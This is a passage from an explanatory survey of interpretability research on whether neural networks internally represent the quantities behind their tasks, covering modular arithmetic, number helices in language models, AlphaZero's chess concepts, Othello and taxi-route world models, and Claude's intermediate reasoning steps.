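sin(300° + 150°) = (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is three o'clock. The network doesn't subtract 12, because 450° and 90° are the same point on the circle. It then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, so 3 scores 1, 4 scores 0.866 and 9 scores −1.

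The gap between the scores for 3 and 4 is small, and with 113 numbers the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. Adding the scores from several dials that turn at different speeds widens the gap. On a second clock dial, where each hour is 150°, 3 again scores 1 but 4 scores −0.866. Over both dials, 3 totals 2, 4 totals 0, and no wrong answer totals more than 1. The main network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five speeds.

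Their evidence is stronger than that of most probing studies because they analysed the network's internal structure and tested the effect of removing parts of it. The weights leading to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five speeds. Along each direction, the sine or cosine of the summed angle explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the hidden units' activity. Removing those ten directions from the hidden layer made the network perform worse than uniform guessing, while removing everything else halved the loss.

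The network did not need these sines and cosines to score well on its training data. It trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and early on memorised them, which gave it near-perfect accuracy on those pairs and poor accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The sines and cosines had been forming gradually before that, and the network did not come to rely on them without some pressure towards simpler solutions, such as a penalty on large weights.

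*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a network that generates an image of the answer. But networks can learn different mechanisms for the same task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers obtained qualitatively different mechanisms by changing the training settings, and simple networks without attention used far more speeds than transformers did.

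### Addition in language models

Language models are trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text, and only a small part of that text is arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, nevertheless found something similar to the dials in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B when these models added numbers from 0 to 99. The hidden state for a number combined its position along a line with its angles on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 tracks whether the number is even, although no one had labelled the numbers with either property.

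To test whether GPT-J used the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, replaced the new number's hidden state with the helix fitted for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the entire original hidden state. A general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

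In GPT-J, attention carries the helices of both numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as evidence that the models add by rotating dials. The evidence is strongest for addition. For integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, the general-purpose summary worked better than the helix, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. Other researchers they cite argue that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons.

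Calendar questions give a clearer example of a quantity the model is never asked to output. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is five months after October, it first computes an ordinary sum, 10 + 5 = 15, and then converts 15 to the third month, March. The number 15 appears in neither the question nor the answer. The model handles hours and days in the same way, and the researchers traced the sum to 28 neurons. A model could also find the month by turning a 12-position dial, as in the clock example, but the two-step method makes sense for a network that has to do many tasks, because it can use one addition mechanism for all of them.

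Longer sums also require a carry, which the models are not asked to output. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined language models adding several numbers and found that their hidden states were grouped by the digit of the answer, with each group subdivided by the carry from the column to the right. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account in which noise in this carry signal explains why wrong answers to sums of about ten digits tend to have a digit that is off by one. One would expect such errors if the models used the carry.

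*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that how text is divided into tokens also determines whether periodic features appear in models trained from scratch on addition. When each number is a single token, several strategies for addition work, and the representation that forms depends on the training algorithm. Number representations that look similar can also function differently in different models, so finding circles in a new model is not enough to show that it adds by rotation.

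### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Language models may pick up human concepts from the human-written text they learn from. AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the result of the game. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead.

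McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to predict a wide range of human chess concepts, such as material balance (which side has the more valuable pieces), king safety, and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They ran the probes at every stage of training and every depth of the network. They could predict many of the concepts more accurately from hidden layers than from the input, which indicates that the network had computed something relevant to them. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

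This comparison with the input matters because some concepts take more computation than others. Material balance is a weighted count of the pieces, so a linear probe could read it from any input that marks where each piece stands, and finding it in a hidden layer is little evidence that the network computed it. Mobility depends on which squares each piece can reach, which depends on what blocks it. If mobility is easier to read from a hidden layer than from the input, the network has computed part of it.

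McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value output from the human concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. Human beginners progress similarly, though the researchers found that AlphaZero's development did not follow the history of human chess. They state that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

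Probing for human concepts can only find concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for new ones. They looked for directions in its hidden states that are associated with a plan, meaning a purposeful sequence of moves, and preferred directions that involve few units. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another network that lacked the concept could learn from it and improve at a related task.

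They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one puzzle, most players would use the rook to capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where the fighting is, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its moves in other positions that illustrated the same concepts. This is unusual evidence that a hidden direction corresponds to something coherent enough to teach. However, four players are a small group, and they may have also learned AlphaZero's general style. The study with grandmasters also doesn't show that AlphaZero's own choices depend on those directions.

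### Energy in a language model's forecasts

Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba, can forecast the motion of a physical system from only a list of positions written as text. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave the 14-billion-parameter version the positions of three masses joined by springs and asked it to forecast the position of the third mass. Its forecasts improved as the history grew from 32 to 512 steps. Some of the numbers in its hidden states correlated with the system's energy, most strongly in the middle layers, and these correlations also grew with the length of the history. The peak correlation with a closely related quantity, kinetic minus potential energy, grew with model size across models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Random numbers of similar magnitude to the energy showed no such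 correlation.

The evidence for total energy is weaker than it looks. Without friction, a system's total energy never changes, so each trajectory supplies only one value, and Song and colleagues analysed 20 successful trajectories for each setting. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and some will match 20 values fairly well by chance. The random numbers are a fair control only if each one also stays fixed for a whole trajectory. Energy also rises with the size of the oscillations, which is visible in the digits. Chance matches are less of a problem for the kinetic and potential energy results, because those quantities change during a trajectory.

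Song and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each part of the hidden state contributed to the forecast. They did not edit the hidden states, because they saw no clear way to construct a direction that would change a continuous quantity such as energy. In successful forecasts, the parts that correlated more strongly with energy contributed more. This pattern did not appear for position, or for energy when a forecast failed. These results make it more plausible that the model uses something related to energy, which is more than Liao and Cao found for their pendulum network. But in almost all the failures, the forecast collapsed to a nearly constant value, so they are a limited comparison group.

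### Can one find the physics in Walrus?

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how fluids and similar systems change over time. Its developers trained it on 19 kinds of simulation, from stellar explosions to sound waves. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) averaged Walrus's hidden states over flows with vortices and over smooth flows, and took the difference between the two averages as a "vortex direction". They added or subtracted this direction while Walrus ran.

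Subtracting this direction removed vortices from a swirling flow, but the edit may have just suppressed all change. Walrus predicts the change from one moment to the next, so suppressing it would also leave the flow in its smooth starting state. Adding the direction is a better test, and it produced vortices in flows that would otherwise have stayed smooth. Fear and colleagues found similar directions for diffusion and for the speed at which a simulation unfolds.

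The vortex direction also worked in systems that were not used to find it. It increased rotation in a simulation of colliding gases, mostly along shock fronts, where one would expect vortices to form. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid vortices, it turned moving spots into spirals. Walrus may therefore have a representation of rotation that applies to several kinds of system.

It's less clear whether the edited simulations obey any physics. Fear and colleagues ask whether the edit slightly changes the flow and Walrus then simulates the consequences, or whether it just makes the picture look more like a vortex. They edited the last block before the output stage, which leaves the second possibility open. When the starting flow was far from forming vortices, they needed an edit so strong that the pressure and velocity became plainly unphysical. In some experiments, adding and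 subtracting the direction both increased the flow's activity, although the two should have opposite effects if the direction simply controls how much vortex there is. Averaging the direction over space removed this problem but weakened the effects.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, looked for physics in Walrus without choosing a direction beforehand. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It produced 22,528 features for a middle layer, which they ranked by how closely each feature's total activity followed enstrophy, a measure of the total rotation in a flow.

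The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy in their reference simulation. They set the significance threshold at 0.30, based on shuffled data, but about 10 per cent of all features exceeded it. With that many matches, correlation with enstrophy is little help in identifying the features that matter. The threshold is also probably too low. Enstrophy changes smoothly over time, so any feature that drifts steadily up or down will tend to correlate with it, and shuffling the time steps removes this effect.

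Some features were active in the same regions of two different simulations at an early step, but the resemblance broke down as the flows developed, and the researchers found no stable match between features and familiar physical quantities. They say this could reflect the limits of sparse autoencoders, or of looking at a single layer, as much as anything about Walrus. The two studies are compatible, because a direction that changes the output in a recognisable way can be a blend of many features, none of which has a recognisable physical meaning by itself. However, the studies do not support the stronger claim that Walrus carries out its predictions in terms of known physical quantities.

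### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, offer the best-known evidence against reading physical understanding into good predictions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, including in solar systems it had not seen. They then asked whether it had found Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

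F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

Probes can't show which decodable quantities a network relies on, so Vafa and colleagues tested how the network learned new tasks. If it already represented the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that govern an orbit, a little further training should be enough for it to predict simple functions of them. It predicted them poorly. They also trained it further to output the force, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). They conclude that the network relies on piecemeal rules of thumb, and they report a similar weakness in networks trained on moves in the board game Othello.

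The force test is harder than it appears because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, which barely affects the orbit of a light planet around a heavy sun. A network could work out every acceleration correctly from the positions and still be unable to give the force. The comparison model that did recover Newton's law received the masses directly. Missing masses can't fully explain the failure, though, since three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all, and a network that tracked acceleration should have shown some dependence on it. But the formulas are fits to poor predictions, so it would be a mistake to treat them as laws the network had adopted.

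Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's token representations with an R² of about 0.86, which is too imprecise for computing distances well.

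Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers directly on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network received. They then probed for the gravitational force and its components, and for a second set of quantities that describe the whole orbit as an ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton.

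| Past positions visible | Probe R² for force | Probe R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, and a hundred are enough to fit an ellipse and continue along it. As in the ratio example, either method works for the same prediction task, and the information available to the network affected which method's quantities it represented more precisely. The difference is one of degree, since many probing studies would count an R² of 0.9 as a success. Liu and colleagues also did not edit the hidden states, and their simulations gave every sun the same gravitational strength, which removes the difficulty about masses. The networks that saw 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions, so a network can lack a precise representation of Newton's force because other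 quantities serve its objective better.

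## Do networks trained only to continue sequences reconstruct the situation behind them?

The orbit networks had to predict positions from data that consisted of positions. Other sequences leave out the situation that determines how they can continue. For example, a list of chess moves doesn't show the position on the board, nor does a list of a taxi's turns show the streets. A network that continues such lists well may have reconstructed the hidden situation, or it may rely on regularities in the lists themselves. Much of the evidence comes from the board game Othello.

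### The Othello experiment

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change to that player's colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who played on a square isn't enough to know who owns it now.

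Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of square names, with a separate token for each of the 60 playable squares. The network was trained only to predict the next move, and it received no information about the board, the colours, the rules or which squares were neighbours.

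In games it had not seen, the trained network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. To check that it wasn't just recalling games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. That network's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the figure of about 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer of the trained network, but above 25 per cent for the untrained one. The trained network therefore seemed to represent the board, though not as simple directions in its activations.

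Finally, Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this representation. They kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the hidden state until the probe classified one chosen square as a different colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer because those layers also draw on unedited information. For an edited board with ten legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's ten most probable moves and counted how many illegal moves were included and how many legal moves were missed.

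Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board, because the edits were designed only to change the probe's reading of one square, without using information about which moves should become legal. For the unreachable boards, the network also couldn't have learned the right moves from a training game with the same board.

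### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes did poorly because Li and colleagues had trained them to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead probed the same network for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. For black and white, the best linear probe reached 75.0 per cent and the best nonlinear probe 98.7 per cent.

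The reason is the exclusive-or problem again:

| Player to move | Colour of disc | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | mine |
| Black | white | yours |
| White | black | yours |
| White | white | mine |

If the hidden state has one direction for a square's owner and another for whose turn it is, finding the colour requires an exclusive-or of the two, which no linear probe can compute. A linear probe can still separate empty squares from occupied ones. About 53 per cent of squares in the data were empty, so a probe that identified those and assigned colours to the rest at random would score 53 plus half of 47, or about 76 per cent, which is almost exactly what the linear colour probe achieved.

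Coding discs by owner also suits the task. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when it refers to "my" discs and "your" discs, so the network needs only one version. The earlier study classified discs as black or white, as a person looking at the board would, and this led it to conclude that the representation was essentially nonlinear.

With linear directions, the edit became a single addition at each layer:

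h′ = h + α d

Here d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and α sets the strength. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The network also had a direction for discs that the latest move had turned over. Subtracting it reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

### Chess games, programs and places

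*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the finding to other architectures, reporting that seven language models trained on Othello moves also recovered the layout of the board. A more serious doubt is that a clear board representation may form only when the training games are random and very numerous, since Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on a network trained on games between people.

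In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the human Othello games, about 133,000, were too few, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games written out character by character. Linear probes on the larger network identified the contents of each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for an untrained network. Unlike AlphaZero's network, which receives the board as input, this one had to infer it from the moves.

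Karvonen then found a piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the hidden state without changing the list of moves. Without the edit, only 40.5 per cent of the network's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, mostly because it often still moved that piece. With the edit, 92.0 per cent were legal. The edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

Human games also reflect the players' skill, which random games do not, so representing skill could help the network predict moves. A probe distinguished weak players from strong ones with 90.5 per cent accuracy, against 69.3 per cent for an untrained network. When Karvonen added a "high skill" direction to the network's activations in games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Without this change, the network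 may have predicted poor moves because the random openings resembled the play of weak players.

Computer programs provide a similar test, because each command changes a state that the program's text doesn't show. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text showed five grids before and after the program ran, followed by the program, but never showed the grids partway through the run. After training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new tasks. While the network was writing, a probe with one hidden layer predicted the robot's direction, its relative position and whether it faced an obstacle, with a combined accuracy of 79.1 per cent.

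Such a probe might be reading a plain record of the commands and working out their effects itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard trained new probes on the same hidden states but changed what the commands meant. If the hidden states held only a record, every set of meanings should be about equally easy to learn. Accuracy fell to 66.7 per cent under one scrambled set, but four of the five commands then turned the robot, up from two, which may make its direction harder to track. Swapping only left and right avoids that problem, and accuracy then fell only to 76.7 per cent. A small drop is expected in this case, because a probe can get the swapped path by reflecting the true one. The results suggest that the network interprets the commands to some extent, but Jin and Rinard did not edit the hidden states to see whether the network uses that interpretation.

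Language models trained on ordinary text may also represent facts about where and when things happened. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude, or for a date. On names left out of the fitting, the largest model gave these results:

| Names | Quantity | Probe R² |
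|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | location | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | location | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | location | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 0.885 |
| News headlines | publication date | 0.746 |

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a good objection to their own map, which is that the model might have only a separate feature for each country. A probe could then learn each country's latitude from its training labels and add up the features, so the geography would be in the probe. When they left whole countries out of the fitting, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where 0.5 is random. The probes tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. The model therefore probably represents some geography beyond country membership, though features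 for larger regions could produce the same result. They also report simple interventions on individual neurons as evidence that the model uses this information. Emneby and colleagues provide separate support for dates, having found that editing birth years in Llama-2-7B changed the decade the model predicted.

### Does the Othello network only know rules of thumb?

Nanda and colleagues point out that the Othello network can't update the board after every move, as a program that plays through the game can, because it has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves. It must work out the board in a more parallel way. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that it does this with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules of thumb.

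*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes one mechanism that Lin and colleagues found. A neuron in an early layer becomes active after a move that traps discs, and it changes the network's board representation so that those discs switch owner. Many such neurons, each handling a few squares, could do what a programmer would do with one general rule.

This is a good reason to doubt that the network contains the rules of Othello in compact form, but not that it represents the board, because the neuron in the example works by updating the board representation. The objection is stronger if the rules of thumb go from moves to predictions without using the board representation.

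Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network sometimes predicts legal moves without first computing the whole board. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a crude rule may be enough to predict them. Even so, editing the network's internal board after move 30 reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably uses both a shortcut and the board, perhaps producing a rough answer in early layers and correcting it later.

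In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) examined whether the board representation is tied to one set of rules. They trained networks on mixtures of standard Othello and variants of it. In one variant, a move turns over only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. A probe fitted on one game could edit the network's board representation in the other almost as well as a probe fitted on that game. So the networks did not build a separate representation for each game, although they had to update the board differently in each. The researchers edited all eight layers at once, which they note may have made the edits stronger than necessary.

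A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. The probe directions for the two versions had an average similarity of only 0.03. After a rotation, this rose to 0.98, whereas shuffled directions reached only 0.68. Chawla and colleagues then fed the network a standard game and rotated its hidden states at a single layer. The network predicted the right moves for the scrambled version nearly perfectly when they did this at any layer except the last. Rules of thumb could still produce the board representation in each version, but the two representations share a structure that doesn't depend on particular tokens.

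A network may represent board positions without representing the rules that connect them. Cao and colleagues gave the original Othello network games containing illegal moves, and found that linear probes could distinguish those moves from legal ones. The probes could also identify whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped no opposing pieces, or was out of turn. It isn't surprising that the network's hidden states contain information about legality, since it was trained to predict legal moves.

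Their second detector, which needed no labels, measured how far the hidden state moved from one turn to the next, relative to what is normal at that stage of a game. Given one illegal and one legal move, it would rank them correctly about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether the game has departed from the rules, but the signal is weak, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether it affects the network's predictions.

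### An impossible map of Manhattan

A network can achieve high accuracy on the next move without representing the state of the game. Imagine a game like Connect Four, with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A network that always picks a column at random will almost always choose a legal move, because columns are rarely full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue for testing longer continuations.

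In one study, researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, one for each street taken. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and some from random walks. Nearly 100 per cent of the networks' top predictions for the next turn were legal.

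The main new test, which Vafa and colleagues call compression, uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same directions must be possible after both. They sampled 30 continuations after the first route and checked whether the network also gave them a reasonable probability after the second. The random-walk network passed in only half of the cases, and the other two networks passed in 10 per cent or less. The random-walk network had passed every time when the continuations were a single move.

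They also drew the map that each network's routes implied, adding a street whenever a route used one that doesn't exist. The random-walk network's map had streets with physically impossible directions and streets that passed over others. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate was much cleaner. When the researchers forced detours by replacing three quarters of the random-walk network's turns with the legal turn it assigned the lowest probability, only 51 per cent of its routes were valid. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

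The Othello network trained on random games passed the same kind of tests, scoring 0.98 for compression. One trained on championship games scored 0.00, and most of its games became invalid when Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of its moves with other legal ones. The zero may exaggerate the problem, because human players may move differently after different openings, even when the board is the same, and a network trained to predict them would reflect that. This doesn't explain why replacing moves led to invalid games.

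### Inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the hidden states of taxis there and subtracting the overall average. These directions identified the taxi's position almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues' probe had already identified it 99 per cent of the time, so evidence about how the network uses the position is more important.

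To test this, Beckmann and colleagues placed the taxi one move from its destination, then edited its position to another intersection from which a different move would reach the same destination. In 200 such cases, the network made the right move for the new position 93 per cent of the time. It made that move 8 per cent of the time when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit.

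To test each street, they inserted an intersection's direction into an otherwise neutral hidden state and gave the network one compass move. The intersection whose direction grew most was the correct next one for 76.6 per cent of the 8,934 streets tested, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3 per cent. To get these right, the network has to represent where each turn leads, not just which turns are legal.

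The network also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a pair of directions in the hidden state that encode the bearing of the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled that way, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99 per cent of moves remained legal, but the share of long trips that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

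The network makes the mistakes that produced the impossible map because it has to fit 4,516 intersection directions into a small part of the hidden state, where 244 dimensions account for 90 per cent of their variation. The directions therefore overlap, and a signal for one intersection also partly activates others. The signal for the true position is normally much the strongest, but if it weakens and the interference grows, another intersection's signal can exceed it. The network may then predict a turn that is legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is.

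The network confuses intersections mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such states make up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of those in rides like the ones used to make the map, but 57.4 per cent of the rides that left the street network did so from one of these states. The confusion also explains why randomly corrupted routes gave a cleaner map, since the network mixes up particular intersections rather than making random errors. Many of these confusions are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

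Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the network placed both taxis at the same, correct intersection. The failures arose during the long continuations. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success on detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. A good deal remains unexplained, because the network still failed more than a quarter of the detour tests with the stronger signal.

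The more favourable reading also applies only to the random-walk network:

| Training routes | Compression score | Intersections decoded reliably | Intersections where position edits usually work | Next intersections recovered by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

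The compression scores are from Vafa and colleagues and the rest from Beckmann and colleagues. "Reliably" means with at least 90 per cent accuracy, which is a strict standard, since Vafa and colleagues' probe was about 91 per cent accurate overall for the shortest-route network. For the first two networks, both the behaviour and the internal representations indicate a poor map. All three networks were trained to predict the next token, so most of the difference between them came from the choice of routes. This is probably because shortest routes leave many legal turns untried, while random walks cover the streets more evenly.

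### When the next step needs less than the full situation

In the taxi network, the legal turns depend on the exact intersection. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines a simpler case, in which the next step depends on less than the full situation. A walker moves at random on a square grid but must be back at its starting point after 20 steps. The best prediction of its whole future depends on its position and the number of steps left, while the best prediction of its next step depends only on the ratio between them.

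For example, a walker that is 5 squares to the right of its endpoint with 15 steps left and a walker that is 4 squares to the right with 12 steps left have the same chances for the next step: 4/9 for left, 2/9 each for up and down, and 1/9 for right. A network trained to predict the next step could treat the two as identical.

In the study's transformers, the hidden states just after the attention layer encoded the logarithm of the number of steps taken and the position divided by that number, which is enough to tell the two walkers apart. Later layers converted this into something closer to the next-step probabilities. Networks trained with two possible endpoints, or with obstacles, had almost the same representation after attention and differed mainly in later layers.

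Position divided by time is the average of the moves so far, which attention can compute easily. The network may therefore represent the walker's situation because it is a convenient intermediate result in computing the next step, rather than because the network needs to predict the whole future. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single hidden state, predicted the walks just as well without a separate stage of this kind. The statistics of the data determine which quantities are useful, and the architecture affects how explicitly the network represents them.

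### What would count as a world model?

Some of the disagreement over the taxi network is about what "world model" means. Vafa and colleagues judge a network by its output, and say it has recovered the world if, after every possible sequence, it allows exactly the continuations that the world allows. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the process behind the data, and the term has that meaning here too. The random-walk network fails the first definition and meets the second, so both groups could accept all of each other's measurements and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

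The first definition does not distinguish a network that has a good map but tracks its position unreliably from one that has no map. The second, taken literally, is too easy to satisfy. Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can reconstruct the board from the list of moves, so a network that merely copied its input would qualify. The usual controls and edits guard against this.

In a third sense, common in research on agents that learn by trial and error, a world model predicts how actions change the situation. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that their map of places isn't a model in this sense. The taxi network comes closer, since it represents where each turn leads. Beckmann and colleagues suggest asking separately how well a network represents its surroundings, keeps track of its position and chooses where to go. That makes a failed test easier to interpret.

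The other disagreements are about evidence, and experiments could settle them. It isn't clear whether the streets that the taxi network failed to rank first are missing from its map or only hard to detect with that test, or how often the Othello network relies on shortcuts late in a game. Language models are even harder to assess. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but scored only 0.21 for compression because it often gave different answers about what could follow from two sets of clues that left the same seatings open. The taxi network shows that a network can get a score like this even when it represents the situation correctly, so researchers would have to look inside GPT-4 to find out which part had failed.

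## Do language models use intermediate concepts that they do not write down?

A language model can write out its intermediate steps before it answers. If it answers immediately instead, any intermediate steps exist only in its hidden states. One example is the sum of 15 that Llama-3.1-8B computed when adding five months to October to get March. Much of the detailed evidence on such steps comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and whose researchers can edit the hidden states of models in commercial use.

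### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the model might have skipped the first step if it had memorised a similar sentence during training.

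The researchers looked for the step by training a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Only a few of these features are active at once. They labelled features by reading the texts that activate them. For this one prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and grouped features with related meanings. One path in the resulting diagram ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas. Another ran from features for the word "capital" to features that promote naming a capital. Both led to features that promote "Austin".

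The diagram describes an imperfect imitation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by editing the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then found features for California by analysing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

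The swap shows that the model can get the state from these features when it picks a capital. It doesn't show how much the model relies on them when nothing is edited, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Their edits pushed the suppressed features below zero, which may have overridden the shortcut as well as removing the intermediate step. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they describe are the successes. The Dallas case is good evidence that a model can take two steps without writing down the first, but weak evidence of how often models do so.

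### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

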